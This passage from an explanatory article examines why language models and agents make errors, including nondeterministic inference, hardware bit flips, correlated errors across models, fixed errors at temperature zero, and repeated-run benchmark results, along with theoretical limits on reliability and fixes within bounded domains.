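Variation between runs can also come from the server, whose load affects the order in which it adds rounded numbers. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first and then adding their sum to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how such small differences spread through the network's layers and into later tokens. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, found that changing server load is the main reason for such variation, both on graphics processors (GPUs), which run most language models, and on other kinds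 of chip.

Operators can remove this source of variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an option in SGLang, a program for running language models, that makes the results independent of other requests but slows the program by 34 percent on average. Users can also supply a seed for each request, which makes even sampled text repeatable. This isn't enough to make an agent's whole run repeatable because, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, a seed cannot keep a web page from changing or an outside service from timing out.

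Hardware faults are harder to eliminate. A chip sometimes returns a wrong result without an error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) notes that this can happen despite robust protection, and that even rare faults matter in large clusters of GPUs. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) distinguishes transient faults, often caused by cosmic radiation, from permanent defects that may show up only occasionally. Repeating a calculation usually corrects the error from a transient fault, but if the defect is permanent, the calculation may have to be repeated on another chip.

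Many faults have no effect on the output. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026), flipping a low-order bit of a number was almost harmless, while the highest bits were the most sensitive. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes flipping single bits in an attention calculation while a small model answered 43 medical exam questions that it had already answered correctly without faults. Flips in the lower 24 bits of the 32-bit numbers changed nothing. Flips in the upper eight changed the text in 84.9 percent of trials but the chosen answer in only 5.8 percent. The model gave its choice early, before the damage could spread, so faults might do more harm in a long chain of thought. Both experiments introduced the faults deliberately, so they don't show how often faults occur in normal use.

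Shared blind spots affect correction most, because a second model may repeat the first one's mistake. Kim and colleagues found an extreme case in a model from Google and one from the company Writer. When both models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 99.87 percent of the time, although the companies have not disclosed any direct relationship between the models.

Some correlations between errors come from the way a system runs its models. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together. Answers drawn independently from one model showed no detectable groups, but groups appeared when all the questions in one pass through the test shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. A system can avoid this by varying the seed and the examples across questions.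 The result only concerns errors on different questions, so a model may still get the same question wrong every time.

### Fixed errors at temperature zero

Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling but not the model's mistakes. Suppose a model chooses between one right and one wrong token, and gives the right one a probability of 60 percent on one prompt and 40 percent on another. With sampling, it sometimes fails on each. With greedy decoding, it always succeeds on the first and always fails on the second, if the arithmetic is repeatable.

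At temperature zero, retrying the same prompt achieves nothing, even with a perfect verifier. With sampling, a system could have retried DeepSeek-R1 on the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi until a solution passed the verifier, but at temperature zero it would mostly have received the same wrong moves again.

Fixed errors also mean that failure in an endless series is not always certain. If a deterministic model is wrong on 0.01 percent of possible tasks and people choose new tasks at random, its chance of completing 10,000 tasks without an error is again 37 percent. But if people repeat the same 1,000 tasks, and the model has done each one correctly, it will continue to do so for as long as the hardware works and nobody changes the software or the prompts, even though it would be wrong on some tasks outside that set.

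### What repeated runs of leading models show

Researchers can separate random errors from fixed ones by running the same task many times. A common measure, passᵏ, is the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts. If the attempts are independent, passᵏ equals the single-attempt success rate raised to the power k, though *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that the two often differ in practice. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which succeeded on 61 percent of single attempts at retail service tasks and on all eight attempts 25 percent of the time. If it had had the same 61 percent chance on every task, the figure for eight attempts would have been about 2 percent, so some tasks must have been much easier for it than others.

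*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 simulated office tasks, such as refunding an order or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted each task 20 times. Software compared the final state of the database with the correct one, so an unwanted change counted as a failure.

| Model | Average success | Tasks solved every time | Sometimes | Never |
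|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

If Claude Opus 5's chance of success had been 66.5 percent on every task, it would probably not have solved any of them 20 times in a row. The 106 tasks that it never solved account for 62 percent of its failed attempts. Tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved account for 70 percent of its failed attempts, compared with only 14 percent for Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3 and Astra have almost the same average, but a retry might avoid most of Kimi-K3's failures and fewer than half of Astra's.

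*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) found a similar shift in agents that diagnose system faults. When a stronger model, Sol, replaced a weaker one, Luna, the share of cases solved in just one or two of three runs fell from 32–36 percent to 7–8 percent. The share solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points, so the stronger model was mainly more consistent. The pattern isn't universal, since the number of office tasks solved on every attempt was lower for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the earlier GPT-5.4.

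Smaller tests also show recurring failures. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analyses, 11 of 13 agents failed every task of one type at least once in three attempts, and failures on these tasks tended to recur. On another type, GPT-6 Astra solved each task either on all three attempts or on none. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) asked agents to reconstruct circuits from experiments on their pins. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 6 of 18 tasks in both of two runs, and GPT-6 Astra passed 5, or 7 when it had information about the circuit's function.

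None of these tests can establish a very low failure rate. A model that fails 14 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. Showing with similar confidence that a failure rate is below 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. Some of the variation in the office tasks also came from outside the agents. Another language model played the customer or employee, and automated judges found that about 6 percent of its follow-up messages contained unsupported claims. Technical errors also counted as failures.

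Errors in such work are hard to correct because a failed attempt can look like a success. Li and colleagues examined almost 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models. In 67 percent of them, the agent had changed a record and ended the conversation cleanly, and the last tool response contained no explicit error. A system that relied on these signs would have accepted that 67 percent.

### Missing information

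A model can also fail because the prompt doesn't contain enough information, and neither more computation nor a lower error rate would help. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a ceiling for this kind of limit. If X is the prompt and Y is the desired answer, the ceiling is

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X;Y) is the amount by which the prompt reduces it. For example, suppose a customer wants one of eight equally likely delivery times, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. In the prompt, the customer specifies only that they want one of the four afternoon times, which leaves 2 bits. The prompt has supplied 1 of the 3 bits, so R* is one third.

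Majumdar proves that no model, whatever its size or design, can produce output containing a larger share of the information about Y than the prompt does. This is because the model works only from the prompt, and processing cannot add information that the prompt lacks.

But R* is not a maximum success rate. In the delivery example, the best guess is right a quarter of the time, not a third. The difference is much larger if the right answer is "yes" 99 percent of the time and the prompt gives no clue about the exceptions. R* is then zero, but a model that always answers "yes" is right 99 percent of the time.

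Majumdar divides the shortfall from 1 into two parts. The first comes from information missing from the prompt, which a search, a tool or a question to the user can supply. In the office tasks, for instance, the simulated user revealed some facts only when the agent asked. The second comes from questions with no settled answer, such as which of two poems is better, and more information cannot remove it. If the prompt fully determines the answer, as in arithmetic or a formal proof, R* is 1, so the ceiling does not imply any errors in following cup swaps, evaluating circuits or solving the Tower of Hanoi.

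According to Majumdar, nobody can observe R* directly, and estimating it from limited data is an open problem. As an illustration, the paper compares the best scores on existing benchmarks. Most writing benchmarks had levelled off well below the maximum score, while the mathematics benchmarks that had levelled off were near the maximum. This fits the theory, but differences in how people score writing and mathematics could produce the same pattern.

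The paper also proves that the success rate falls at least exponentially with the length of the answer. But the proof assumes that the error rate at each step never drops below some positive level while the answer is still acceptable, and that later tokens never undo an error. These assumptions are close to LeCun's, so the proof does not explain why the error rate would have a positive minimum.

### Reliability within a bounded domain

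Most systems do a limited range of work, such as reviewing one kind of contract. In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes reliability more achievable. They first prove that no finite set of fixes covers every failure if new kinds keep appearing that earlier fixes miss. This is a worst-case result, and they point out that the total probability of the uncovered failures might be tiny.

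Their positive argument concerns a domain in which the kinds of input, the tools, the sources of knowledge and the standards for a correct answer stay fixed for some period. They assume that such a domain has a limited number of failure types, |C|, and that a few common types cause most of the errors. If e is the error rate on difficult decisions and ε is the target, then

m ≥ |C|^(1 − ε/e)

fixes are enough. With 17 failure types, ten fixes would reduce an error rate of 10 percent to below 2 percent. The formula assumes that fixing the m most common types removes a share ln m / ln |C| of the errors.

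The 2 percent error rate applies to one difficult decision, so an answer with 50 of them would still be right only 36 percent of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that as the number of decisions grows, making entire answers reliable requires fixing nearly every type of failure.

Some fixes make a type of error impossible. Proof checkers, for example, reject invalid proofs. Constrained decoding assigns zero probability to any token that would break a required format, so the output always has the right form, though its content may still be wrong.

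The evidence that failures fall into a few types is weaker than it looks. In one collection of programming results from 14 models, two kinds of error message accounted for 86.35 percent of the failures. But one of them, AssertionError, usually means only that a program failed a test, which can happen for many reasons. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that published categories are an imperfect guide to the underlying causes, and that nobody has tested their framework on agents.

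A bounded domain also makes exhaustive testing possible if the system is deterministic. If users could submit only 10,000 different requests, a team could test each one once and correct every failure it found. No unknown errors would then remain except those from hardware faults or later changes. If the system samples its outputs, one successful test of a request does not rule out a later failure on the same request. Open-ended conversation has far too many possible requests to test this way.

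### Computers and people

Ordinary computers also have an error rate floor above zero, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit in any of them. Over an endless series of calculations, a computer of fixed size is as certain to make an error as a language model with such a floor. Long calculations are still practical because faults are rare and engineers can add error correction, which von Neumann showed can work even in machines built from much less reliable parts.

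The same reasoning applies to people, who have some chance of making a mistake in any task. An accountant who makes one error in 10,000 entries is almost certain to make one during a career. Firms therefore have a second person check important accounts, which works best if that person tends to make different mistakes.

Averaging may reduce error less for language models than for people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, while the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging any number of forecasters reduces the variance of their errors no more than averaging 1.3 independent ones would. At 0.2, the limit is five. However, the human figures come from earlier research, and errors correlate partly because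 a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The gap may therefore be smaller on tasks where the prompt determines the answer.
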